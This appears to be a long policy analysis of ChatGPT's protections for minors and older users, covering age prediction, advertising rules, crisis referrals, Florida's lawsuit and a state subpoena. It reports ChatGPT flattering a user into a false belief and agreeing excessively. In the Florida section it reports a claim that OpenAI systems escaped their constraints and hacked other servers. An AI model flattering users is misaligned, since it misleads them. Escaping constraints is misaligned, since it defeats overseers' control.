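Their distinction between comfort and exploitation is sensible, but a company cannot easily tell the two apart from usage figures. A widow who chats for an hour every evening may be less lonely because of it, or she may have stopped calling her sister. A survey of satisfied users would not settle this. Neither would a finding that heavy users are lonelier, since lonely people may chat the most. A convincing study would assign similar people to use a chatbot or not, follow them for months, and measure both their contact with other people and how they felt.

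### Whether age should bring extra protection

After the Connecticut suit, OpenAI listed protections that applied to users in general, except for parental controls, which were for teenagers' families. Adults can now name a trusted contact in ChatGPT, but that feature is not specific to older people either. The question is whether a company should treat a user differently because she is 75.

There are reasons to design protections for older users. Dementia becomes more common with age, and fraudsters target older people, many of whom have savings. New York and California already recognise this in law, with extra penalties when victims are older. A company that knows a group is at greater risk and designs nothing for it may look careless, especially when it has built a separate experience for teenagers.

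But the comparison with teenagers is limited, because ordinarily nobody has the right to supervise a 75-year-old, who has run her own life for more than half a century. A 14-year-old has parents with legal authority over her, and she will outgrow the restrictions. The police who came to Wongbandue's house could not keep him there, even though his family was frightened for him. A company whose software restricted him because of his age would have claimed an authority that the officers did not have.

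Age is also a crude guide to who needs help. Suppose one in ten users over 65 has a serious cognitive impairment. A rule restricting everyone over 65 would limit nine capable people for every one it was meant to protect, and many of the nine would find it insulting. It would also miss Soelberg, who was 56. Such a rule seems patronising or discriminatory if it removes topics or features that younger adults can use.

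The objection is much weaker against measures that restrict the company instead of the user. Neither higher penalties for harming older people nor safety testing stops an 80-year-old from asking ChatGPT whatever they like. Researchers have posed as 13-year-olds to see what ChatGPT would tell them. OpenAI could run similar tests with simulated users who are bereaved, forgetful or worried about a bill, and publish the results by age group. The December letter's demands for safety testing could easily have included this.

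Some rules would help older people most while applying to everybody, so they would not require a user's date of birth. A chatbot should tell the truth when a user sincerely asks whether he is talking to a real person, and it should never invite him to meet it in person. Adults who enjoy romantic roleplay would lose very little under these rules, which might have kept Wongbandue at home.

A company could also respond to signs of confusion at any age. Wongbandue told the chatbot about his stroke, so no guess about his health would have been needed. Guessing is riskier because typing errors, tiredness or a second language can resemble cognitive decline, and software that quietly labelled users as impaired would be collecting very sensitive health information. It would be safer for the chatbot to slow down, use plainer language and suggest talking to someone the user trusts, because a mistaken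 suggestion would do little damage.

Alerts to a relative are harder to get right. Older people could opt in while well, which would answer most of the objection about autonomy. But relatives sometimes steal from them, and an illness that makes them suspicious of their family may lead them to turn the alerts off. In Soelberg's case, the obvious person to notify was his mother. An alert might have given her time to get help or leave the house, but if he had found out, he might have taken it as proof that she was spying on him.

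## Age prediction, advertising limits and crisis contacts, January to June 2026

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) had set out the plan the previous September. The software was meant to identify teenagers whom the 2025 protections had missed because the teenagers gave a false age. Within three weeks OpenAI was also using it to help decide who saw advertising, and hoped to use it to decide who could access erotica.

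### How ChatGPT estimates an age

The software bases its prediction on account details and activity. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) mentions how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. None of these reveals much alone, since many teachers and parents also ask about algebra at four in the afternoon, but a model can still make a reasonable guess by combining them.

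ChatGPT switches on the under-18 experience if it estimates that a user may be under 18. This experience has much the same content restrictions as an account linked to a parent's, but also restricts depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it also defaults to this safer version when it is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information.

The age-prediction software can classify a user as a teenager even if they gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. A later prediction can also move someone who has used the adult version for a year into the teenage one. OpenAI then emails them to ask them to verify their age, and their account stays open in the meantime.

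### Proving that you are an adult

An adult the software misjudges can prove their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. When it has both, it checks the date of birth and compares the two faces. Users may cover the ID number.

OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and never passes them on. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age.

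Complaints began soon after the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teenage version who thought proving their age would invade their privacy. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* called the system Persona's biometric verification "in large-language camouflage", because adults who appeal end up scanning their faces.

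OpenAI says nobody has to verify their age, since people can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections on. That is true in most places, but an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager must still either accept a restricted product or send a picture of their face to a company they did not choose. Deleting the images after a week reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it. For people who object to the prediction itself, the main way to stop OpenAI from guessing their age is to give Persona proof of it, though they can also object by email.

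The appeal process is narrower than OpenAI first suggested. In January, OpenAI said that adults misjudged as minors would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. By November 2026, according to its help page, verification was not available for every account. Adults could still verify at any time if a new age prediction had moved them out of the adult version, but others had to check whether their account offered verification.

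OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that some countries legally require users to verify their age before they can continue, and gives Italy's arrangements as an example.

### How often the system is wrong

The most widely reported error rate comes from the Wall Street Journal. At one point the system mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would give about 12 million minors the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Both statements may be right, but they don't show whether the error rate has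 improved.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gave a different figure, reporting that about 10 per cent of users were misclassified in internal testing. A rate for all users is much less informative than a rate for minors. If a tenth of users are minors, software that called everybody an adult would be wrong about only 10 per cent of users, yet miss every minor.

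Neither figure gives the share of adults whom the system restricts by mistake, or the ages of the minors it misses. A 17-year-old who is a month from turning 18 probably uses ChatGPT much as an 18-year-old does, so confusing the two may do little harm, but missing a 13-year-old is worse. The states could ask OpenAI for its error rates at each age, which would be far more useful than a single average.

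The only detailed outside test, run in September 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, was less encouraging. Researchers pretended to be young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, summer camps, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said they were 13. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but the protections stayed off and nobody had to verify their age.

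Several accounts are too few to give an error rate, and seven days may be too short for software that relies partly on long-term patterns. But OpenAI had said it would choose the safer version when information was incomplete, and a week-old account whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13 seems a clear case for doing so. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it assesses, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

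The test also matters for state AI companion laws that depend on what a company knows about a user's age. A state could argue that OpenAI had reason to believe a user was a minor when ChatGPT had just told her she was 13. OpenAI could answer that a sentence in a chat is poor evidence, since adults also write in children's voices, for example when drafting a novel. A parent who saw ChatGPT mention her child's age would still probably assume the protections were on.

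### What happens when OpenAI moves the threshold

Age-prediction software normally scores each account on how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company restricts accounts that score above a threshold it chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 belong to minors. That proportion is probably close to the real one, since ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18 in early 2026 and more than a billion users in all by September. If the system misses 12 per cent of minors, it gives 12,000 of them the adult version and correctly flags the other 88,000. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 900,000 adults, it restricts 45,000 of them. Adults then hold about 34 per cent of the 133,000 flagged accounts.

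The table compares that setting with two others. All the rates are illustrative except the 12 per cent, which is the reported one.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors who get the adult version | Adults restricted by mistake | Flagged accounts that belong to minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 41% |
| Middle | 12% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 66% |
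| High | 25% | 2% | 25,000 | 18,000 | 81% |

The lower the threshold, the more adults are restricted for each additional minor protected. Lowering it from high to middle protects 13,000 more minors and restricts 27,000 more adults, about two for each minor. Lowering it from middle to low protects another 7,000 minors but restricts 90,000 more adults, about 13 for each minor.

Thirteen may still be acceptable if the restrictions are mild and an adult can lift them in a minute, but it is harder to defend if lifting them requires a passport. The appeal process therefore matters to teenagers as well as adults, because the easier it is for adults to correct a mistake, the lower OpenAI can reasonably set the threshold. OpenAI says it is working on better signals, which would reduce both errors.

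Public complaints are a bad guide to where the threshold should be. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version will complain, but a 14-year-old given the adult version has no reason to tell anyone. If OpenAI adjusted the system mainly in response to complaints, it would tend to give more minors the adult version. The states could reasonably request records of who chose the threshold and what they knew about both kinds of error.

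### The dispute over erotica

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult also depends on what the adult version contains. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that the plan created an urgent need for age checks that work on a large scale.

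Altman had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing only hours earlier. When the company briefed the eight advisers in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan to allow erotica. They thought that it could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably find a way to access it. One adviser, citing users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told them that it intended to go ahead, but only with text, not explicit images, audio or video.

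The 12 per cent figure made the advisers' second objection hard to dismiss. But Altman had promised erotica to *verified* adults, and OpenAI could have required an identity document from anybody who wanted to turn the feature on. That would have kept out minors whom the software had mistaken for adults. The Next Web reported that the company relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks. Some adults would certainly have refused to show identification, with good reason, since a leak could embarrass them badly. Losing those users seems tolerable for an optional feature, much more so than demanding documents from everyone who wants help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

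OpenAI's plan for an erotic chatbot had problems that better age checks would not have solved. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. Some staff doubted that the feature suited OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw little profit in it compared with the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI postponed it several times. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 26 March that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

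The decision made each mistake about a minor's age less serious but did not reduce the number of mistakes. A 14-year-old whom the system classifies as an adult cannot get erotica, but the restrictions on roleplay, dieting and violence still don't apply to her, and she can see advertising.

### Advertising

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) on 16 January, four days before it began rolling out age prediction. It started showing ads in the United States on 9 February and expanded to other countries later in the year. The ads appear for users of the free version and of Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month at its American launch. People on more expensive plans see no ads.

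The ads are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI matches them to the subject of the conversation, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Unless the user turns personalisation off, OpenAI also uses past chats and earlier reactions to ads. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot influence the answers or read the chats, and learn only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

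OpenAI also promised not to show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At launch, it ruled out ads near the topics of health, mental health and politics. The current rules, described in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, are more complicated.

| Who is using ChatGPT on the free version | Can ads appear? |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old who gave her real age | No |
| A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult | Yes |
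| A person of any age who has not logged in | Yes, if the ad suits all audiences |
| An adult discussing their own health | No |
| An adult asking for general medical or financial information | Possibly, since April 2026 |
| A 75-year-old | Yes, on the same terms as other adults |

The institute saw no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, so the promise appears to hold when OpenAI knows the user's age. But ChatGPT often recommended products to these accounts, with photographs, prices and links. These recommendations are not ads if nobody paid for them, but a 13-year-old may not see the difference. The researchers also found that personalised ads were switched on by default in the settings when they created the teenage accounts.

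They objected that the promise appears in OpenAI's help pages and not in its legal terms. A deception claim can be based on a help page too, but OpenAI can change a help page whenever it likes. In its comparison of adult and teenage accounts, OpenAI says only that ads are not "currently" shown to teenagers.

In April OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where people ask for medical, legal or financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI described this as a more precise approach. Ads are still barred from conversations about a user's personal or mental health, and OpenAI staff must individually approve each advertiser in health care, finance and legal services. OpenAI's *Ad policies* also bars ads from certain conversations about hardship or emotional vulnerability.

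These limits are sensible in principle but hard for software to apply. A retired man who asks how annuities work might now see an ad from an approved finance company. If he writes that he has lost most of his savings and can't sleep, he should see none. But many people start with a general question about money because they are in that kind of trouble, and they may not mention it until several messages later.

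No advertising rule is specific to older users. They benefit from the limits on ads related to health and hardship, and OpenAI says it is building protections against scams and misleading ads, which would help them more than most people. OpenAI could go further without estimating users' ages. For example, keeping ads for high-risk investments out of conversations about retirement savings would protect many older people and restrict only advertisers.

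The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asked before the launch whether OpenAI's voluntary limits would hold once advertising became central to its business. The April change is early evidence that some will loosen. OpenAI had allowed for such changes by saying it would expand as its safeguards matured. But in its February announcement, updated in August, OpenAI still says that ads are not eligible to appear near topics "like health", and a parent or patient who relied on this could misunderstand the current rule.

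OpenAI also states that it does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. Before February it earned nothing directly when a free user chatted for an extra hour, but now it has more chances to show that user an ad. This gives OpenAI an incentive to increase the time people spend, though it does not prove bad conduct. Records of what its product teams measured and rewarded could show whether OpenAI has resisted that incentive.

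### Directing people to outside help

When ChatGPT detects that a user may be in crisis, it is supposed to direct them to people who can help, such as a crisis line, a doctor or somebody they trust. The institute measured how often it did so on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. First, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. The researchers sent the prompts in July and early August 2026, and again after OpenAI released a new version for teenagers on 18 August. The table shows the share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States.

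| Subject | July and early August | After 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

The overall fall partly reflects a change in the kind of help ChatGPT recommended. The share of replies that offered any resource, whether a crisis line, a named kind of professional or general medical help, fell only from 77 to 74 per cent. The share that told the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 per cent. For many 13-year-olds a parent is more useful than a telephone number, but a teenager who is afraid of her father needs the number too, and ChatGPT often cannot know when it is talking to one.

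The result for suicide and self-harm is the most worrying, because 12 per cent of those replies in each period offered no crisis line, professional or medical resource. Sending everybody to a crisis line would not be a good answer either, because a teenager who keeps getting a helpline number when she asks about concentrating in class may stop reading it. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder needed a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT supplied one for 27.

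ChatGPT also asked fewer questions after the August change. Before it, nearly every reply to the serious prompts contained at least one question, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, 13 per cent did. Clinicians ask whether someone is safe right now to decide whether to call an ambulance or make an appointment, and a chatbot that doesn't ask may have to respond without that information.

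The new teenage settings may not have caused these changes, since OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two tests. The researchers also did not measure how often their scorers agreed. Still, they used the same prompts both times, and a fall from 63 to 3 per cent is too large for inconsistent scoring alone to explain.

Even a perfect referral relies on the user to take the next step, and they may be in no state to do so. For a teenager with a linked account, an alert to a parent can partly make up for that. An adult can name a trusted contact in ChatGPT, such as a sister, neighbour or old friend. This suits adults better than a parental alert would, because they choose whether to name someone, and whom.

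People have to think of naming a crisis contact before they need one. Those who have never had a mental health crisis have little reason to do so, and those in a crisis may not want to. OpenAI could invite every adult to name a contact when they open an account. If ChatGPT suggested naming a contact only after a user had confided in it, the user might see the suggestion as a threat to report them and stop talking. The most isolated users may have nobody to name, so the quality of ChatGPT's reply and of the crisis line it recommends would matter most for them.

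## The June 2026 subpoena and OpenAI's answer

Florida was already suing OpenAI when New York served its subpoena on 12 June 2026. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation on 9 April in a post on X, saying that the company's activities had "hurt kids" and endangered Americans, according to Fabbro's *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He opened a criminal investigation on 21 April and filed a civil lawsuit on 1 June, the first by any state against OpenAI.

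### Florida's criminal investigation

The criminal investigation concerns an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six others (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the attack. According to The Next Web, the conversations included questions about weapons, timing and places on campus. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

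ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to charge the company or somebody who works there. They are looking at Florida's law on principals, which covers anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime, according to The Capitolist's *Florida opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting* (2026). Such laws generally require the helper to have intended to help, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew what Ikner was planning. Uthmeier said he was uncertain whether OpenAI had any criminal liability, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). He wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", the last of which sounds more like negligence than a crime.

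His subpoenas asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials since March 2024 on users who threaten harm and on when it reports crimes to the police. Ikner was a university student, so his case provides little evidence of how ChatGPT treats minors. But a company's rules on when to call the police about a violent adult probably overlap with its rules on a teenager in danger, and Florida may have obtained some of the documents the coalition also wanted.

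OpenAI answered that ChatGPT was "not responsible for this terrible crime". The company said it had contacted the police after the shooting to share information about the account.

### What Florida alleges about children

Florida's *Complaint* has 83 pages and ten counts, nine of which also name Sam Altman personally. Four counts are under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, a defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the trade practices act, twice New York's basic maximum. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

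Florida's complaint opens with a picture of OpenAI's web page on parental controls, as Waagmeester (2026) described in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*. The state's first words, "Not so", dispute the page's slogan, "Built with safety in mind".

Florida says tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13, but gives no source for the figure. It alleges that the free version has no age check, that the paid version asks for an age but never verifies it, and that ChatGPT has "no ability to inform parents" of what their children discuss. It also says the product's humanlike manner and tendency to agree with users make teenagers dependent on it.

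Some of this was out of date when Florida filed it. OpenAI had been rolling out age prediction since January, but Florida never discusses it in the complaint. Florida also says that ChatGPT cannot inform parents, then acknowledges two paragraphs later that OpenAI sends alerts about linked accounts in "limited situations". The allegation about age checks is probably more accurate for people who use ChatGPT without logging in, because the age prediction software has little information about them.

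The fraud count rests on one sentence from OpenAI's marketing: "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." OpenAI could say that by "helps" it promised assistance, not a result. It would have more trouble defending "by default," which a parent could easily take to mean that a teenager gets the protections automatically. That is true only if the teenager gives a real age or the software guesses it correctly. Under the trade practices act, the state would only have to show that the sentence was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment.

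The unconscionability count looks weaker. Florida says in its complaint that a court must find contract terms that unreasonably favour one side, but Florida identifies no such term. It instead alleges that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safeguards. It does fairly point out that a child has no realistic chance to negotiate with OpenAI.

### The evidence behind the complaint

Uthmeier sued less than eight weeks after announcing his investigation. The complaint relies on news stories, academic studies, OpenAI's public statements and other people's lawsuits, and it cites no internal document that Florida obtained from OpenAI.

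Much of the research on teenagers is about chatbots in general. Andrew Clark, a Boston University psychiatrist, found that chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month in 90 per cent of his tests. His result combines several products, so it does not give a rate for ChatGPT. A Florida Atlantic University survey, in which 13 per cent of teenage chatbot users reported seeing suicidal messages, has the same limitation. A Drexel University study found signs of addiction in Reddit posts by teenagers who worried that they relied too much on AI companions, so it can show what dependence feels like but not how common it is.

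The complaint also names no child from Florida. It describes the deaths of two teenagers, Adam Raine from California and Sam Nelson from Texas. Nelson's parents say ChatGPT told him that a dangerous combination of drugs was safe. Naming no Florida child need not defeat a consumer protection case, but Florida also claims that ChatGPT has caused its own minors to harm themselves and suffer cognitive decline, and it will need evidence of this to win damages.

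Older people hardly appear in the complaint. It mentions the killing of Suzanne Adams, but none of its requests is specific to older users. Its material on health advice is still relevant to them. In one study it cites, two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a chatbot. The chatbot correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

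### Children under 13 and the argument over the court

One count uses the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in an unusual way. Under the act, a service not aimed at children needs a parent's consent only if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. Florida says OpenAI has that knowledge because the press has widely reported that children use ChatGPT.

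This argument is weak, because knowing that some children use a product is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. Florida would have a stronger case with accounts whose owners had told ChatGPT they were 11. Only OpenAI's records could show how many such accounts exist and what the company did about them.

Florida argues that breaking the federal act is an unfair practice under state law, and it expressly disclaims any federal claim. OpenAI nevertheless moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida called the company's reasons for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused OpenAI of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026).

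In September a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court. According to *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), also from Mealey's, the judge ruled that the state consumer protection claims did not fall under federal jurisdiction merely because they depended on a violation of federal law. The ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, but it will encourage other states that want to use the children's privacy act and keep their cases in their own courts. The judge did not decide whether Florida's allegations are true.

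On 28 September Florida asked the state court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all, and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. This went much further than its June request for an order to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that Uthmeier cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers.

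Those incidents may be a good reason to regulate AI development, but they have little to do with whether a 16-year-old should be able to get help with chemistry homework. A ban on minors would also rely on the same uncertain age estimates as OpenAI's current protections, unless every adult in Florida had to prove their age. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request.

### What the coalition asked for

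The multistate coalition demanded documents before accusing OpenAI of anything. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and its reporters had seen the subpoena, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026). The mention of seniors therefore rests on more than the unnamed source who described the subpoena to Méndez and Seetharaman at Reuters.

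Political Wire's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026) quotes the Journal's list of subjects, which matches Reuters's list except that it adds sycophancy. Both lists give only headings, so they do not show what period the subpoena covers, how old a "senior" is, or exactly what OpenAI must hand over. The table suggests what the states could obtain under each heading if they asked the right questions.

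| Subject | What documents could show about young users | What documents could show about older users |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | How often minors whom the age software missed have seen ads | Whether advertisers can reach people through talk of retirement or widowhood, and how many complain about misleading ads |
| Engagement and retention | Which features bring teenagers back, and how late at night they chat | Whether staff have studied people who live alone and chat for hours |
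| Consumer and health data | Whether OpenAI trained models on conversations with children under 13 | What ChatGPT remembers about a person's medicines, savings and relatives |
| Minors and seniors | How long reviewers take to alert a parent, and what parents complain about | Whether OpenAI has any research or policy on older users |
| Deep learning models | Results of safety tests that simulate teenagers | Results of tests that simulate confused or bereaved users, if there are any |
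| Sycophancy | How often the model endorses a teenager's plan to diet or cut off friends | How often it endorses stopping a medicine or distrusting a relative |
| Company policies | Earlier drafts of the under-18 principles, and objections to them | Rules on fraud and on medical or financial advice |

The Next Web added that the states wanted to know how OpenAI markets ChatGPT to children and seniors and what safety testing its policies require before a release. Those topics would fit under the headings for advertising and company policies, but the Journal's list does not include them.

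### Engagement records

Documents on engagement may be the most useful to the states, because they could show what OpenAI was trying to achieve. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations by suggesting where they might go next. Users will recognise these suggestions, which are often helpful. The documents could also show whether OpenAI tested how the suggestions affect different age groups.

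Suppose the company tests a friendlier way of ending its chatbot's replies. The share of users who come back the next day rises from 40 to 41 per cent among adults and from 40 to 50 per cent among teenagers. If a tenth of users are teenagers, the overall figure rises to about 42 per cent, with teenagers accounting for more than half of the increase. A product team that looked at the figures by age and launched the change anyway would have much more to explain than one that saw only the small overall improvement.

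A rise in teenage use would not prove harm by itself, because the teenagers might be revising for exams. The states would need to compare the usage figures with other records, such as the time of day, the subjects discussed and the number of warnings about self-harm.

### Sycophancy and the models

Florida and OpenAI give incompatible accounts of sycophancy. Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI designed it as a feature to draw people into longer conversations and sell them subscriptions. OpenAI has described the worst episode, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, as a training mistake that it reversed within days. Records of training and testing could show which account is closer to the truth. Emails showing that staff kept a flattering model because it lengthened conversations would badly damage OpenAI's position. Evidence that staff repeatedly tried and failed to remove the flattery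 would support the company, though it would raise the question of why OpenAI released the model.

Florida's figures on sycophancy are suggestive but limited. The state cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Many ordinary questions deserve a yes, so the ratio does not measure how often the answer was wrong. Florida also cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT persuaded over several weeks that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of their exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent.

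The method used in Brooks's case could work on a larger scale. The states could ask OpenAI to take a random sample of accounts in each age group and count how often the model agreed with something false or dangerous. They could then learn whether ChatGPT treats teenagers or people over 65 worse than a 40-year-old, which no published study has settled.

It would also require someone to read thousands of private conversations, or at least run software over them, and some of these conversations are about abuse, sex or suicide. OpenAI could reasonably object to handing them to state employees. It would be better for an independent researcher to do the counting and give both sides only the totals.

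### What OpenAI may know about seniors

OpenAI probably has far fewer documents about older users than about minors. It has built software, settings and a set of written principles for teenagers, and each of those projects will have produced test results and arguments between colleagues. OpenAI has publicly described nothing comparable for people over 65. Its age prediction does not identify them, so the company would have to find them mainly by the ages people gave when they signed up.

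Even a thin response would be informative. If OpenAI never studied older users, the states would struggle to show that it knew of a special danger and hid it, but the company would also find it hard to argue that it had taken reasonable care. The coalition might examine whether OpenAI changed anything internally after the states' warnings in late 2025.

### The reported concerns

ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that the states are examining whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use, whether its safeguards against harmful conversations are good enough for children and other people at risk, and whether OpenAI has been open about the dangers.

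This is plausible, since similar concerns appear in the December letter and in Florida's lawsuit. But ConsumerAffairs attributes part of its account only to unspecified "reports" and gives no source for the rest. It may have inferred the concerns from the subpoena's headings, treating a request for documents on engagement as evidence that the attorneys general suspected excessive use. They could ask how a company measures engagement because they suspect it of exploiting lonely people, but they could also ask as a routine part of an investigation.

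The difference also affects what readers can infer from the word "seniors". The Journal's list shows that the states asked about seniors, but not that they have evidence of ChatGPT harming this group. None of the three concerns in ConsumerAffairs' account is specific to old age.

### Who is in the coalition

New York's leading role is certain, since its attorney general sent the subpoena. Reports differ about the others.

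| State | Reported role | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Served the subpoena; a leader | The Journal, Reuters and others |
| Colorado | A leader | The New York Times, as ABA Journal reported |
| California | A leader | ConsumerAffairs, which names no source |

The reports are compatible, because the Times said only that New York and Colorado were *among* the leaders. Colorado's role is better supported than California's because the Times did its own reporting. California would be a natural member, given its dealings with OpenAI in 2025, but it did not sign the December letter and might have preferred to act alone again. Its leadership is best treated as unconfirmed until a better source appears.

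The number 42 is probably a mistake. The Next Web and Harvey both state it as fact, but the Journal's opening sentence, as Political Wire quotes it, says only "a coalition of state attorneys general". Reuters, the Associated Press and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) give no number either.

Bernama's story, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, uses the number 42 twice, once for the coalition behind the subpoena and once for "the 42 state attorneys general" who had written to OpenAI and its competitors about vulnerable users. The second group is evidently the signatories of the December letter. A journalist reading the story could easily have made the mistake of treating the two groups as one.

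The attorneys general investigating OpenAI might be the same ones who signed the December letter, since those who sign a letter together often go on to investigate together. But none of the reports names any of the four states that led the letter as a leader of the investigation, and not all of the letter's 42 signatories were from states. The size of the coalition is therefore unknown, though New York and apparently Colorado lead it.

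The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general on 13 June and had received no answers when it published Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). No office appears to have publicly confirmed its involvement in the investigation since. OpenAI acknowledged the subpoena and then said on 15 June that it was working with the attorneys general, according to Miller's *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (2026).

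More about the investigation may become public through OpenAI's planned public share offering. The company filed confidentially for the offering on 8 June, four days before the subpoena arrived. The Next Web expected OpenAI to have to disclose the investigation in its prospectus, the document that describes a company's risks to investors. The prospectus might not name the states, but the company's lawyers would have to be careful about its contents.

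### OpenAI's statement

OpenAI first responded on the evening of 12 June with a two-sentence statement. The company said it worked every day to bring the benefits of AI to people safely, took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively with their offices". The next day it gave the Associated Press a longer statement that listed its protections. Each item refers to something OpenAI had already built or promised, though some are imprecisely worded.

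The phrase "today's ChatGPT" limits OpenAI's answer to the June 2026 version. The product had changed a great deal since Adam Raine used it, so a description of that version doesn't answer a claim about 2024 or 2025. The description is more relevant to what a court should order next. A company that has already fixed a problem can argue that an injunction is unnecessary, and a judge may reduce the penalty for a company that acted quickly.

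The "more protective experience for minors" is the under-18 version of ChatGPT. In the same sentence, OpenAI extends the claim to "people experiencing difficult situations", which probably refers to the training on distress, psychosis and emotional reliance that it announced in October 2025. Those changes apply at any age, so this is the part of the statement that could cover a bereaved or confused older person, though only when the model detects the difficulty.

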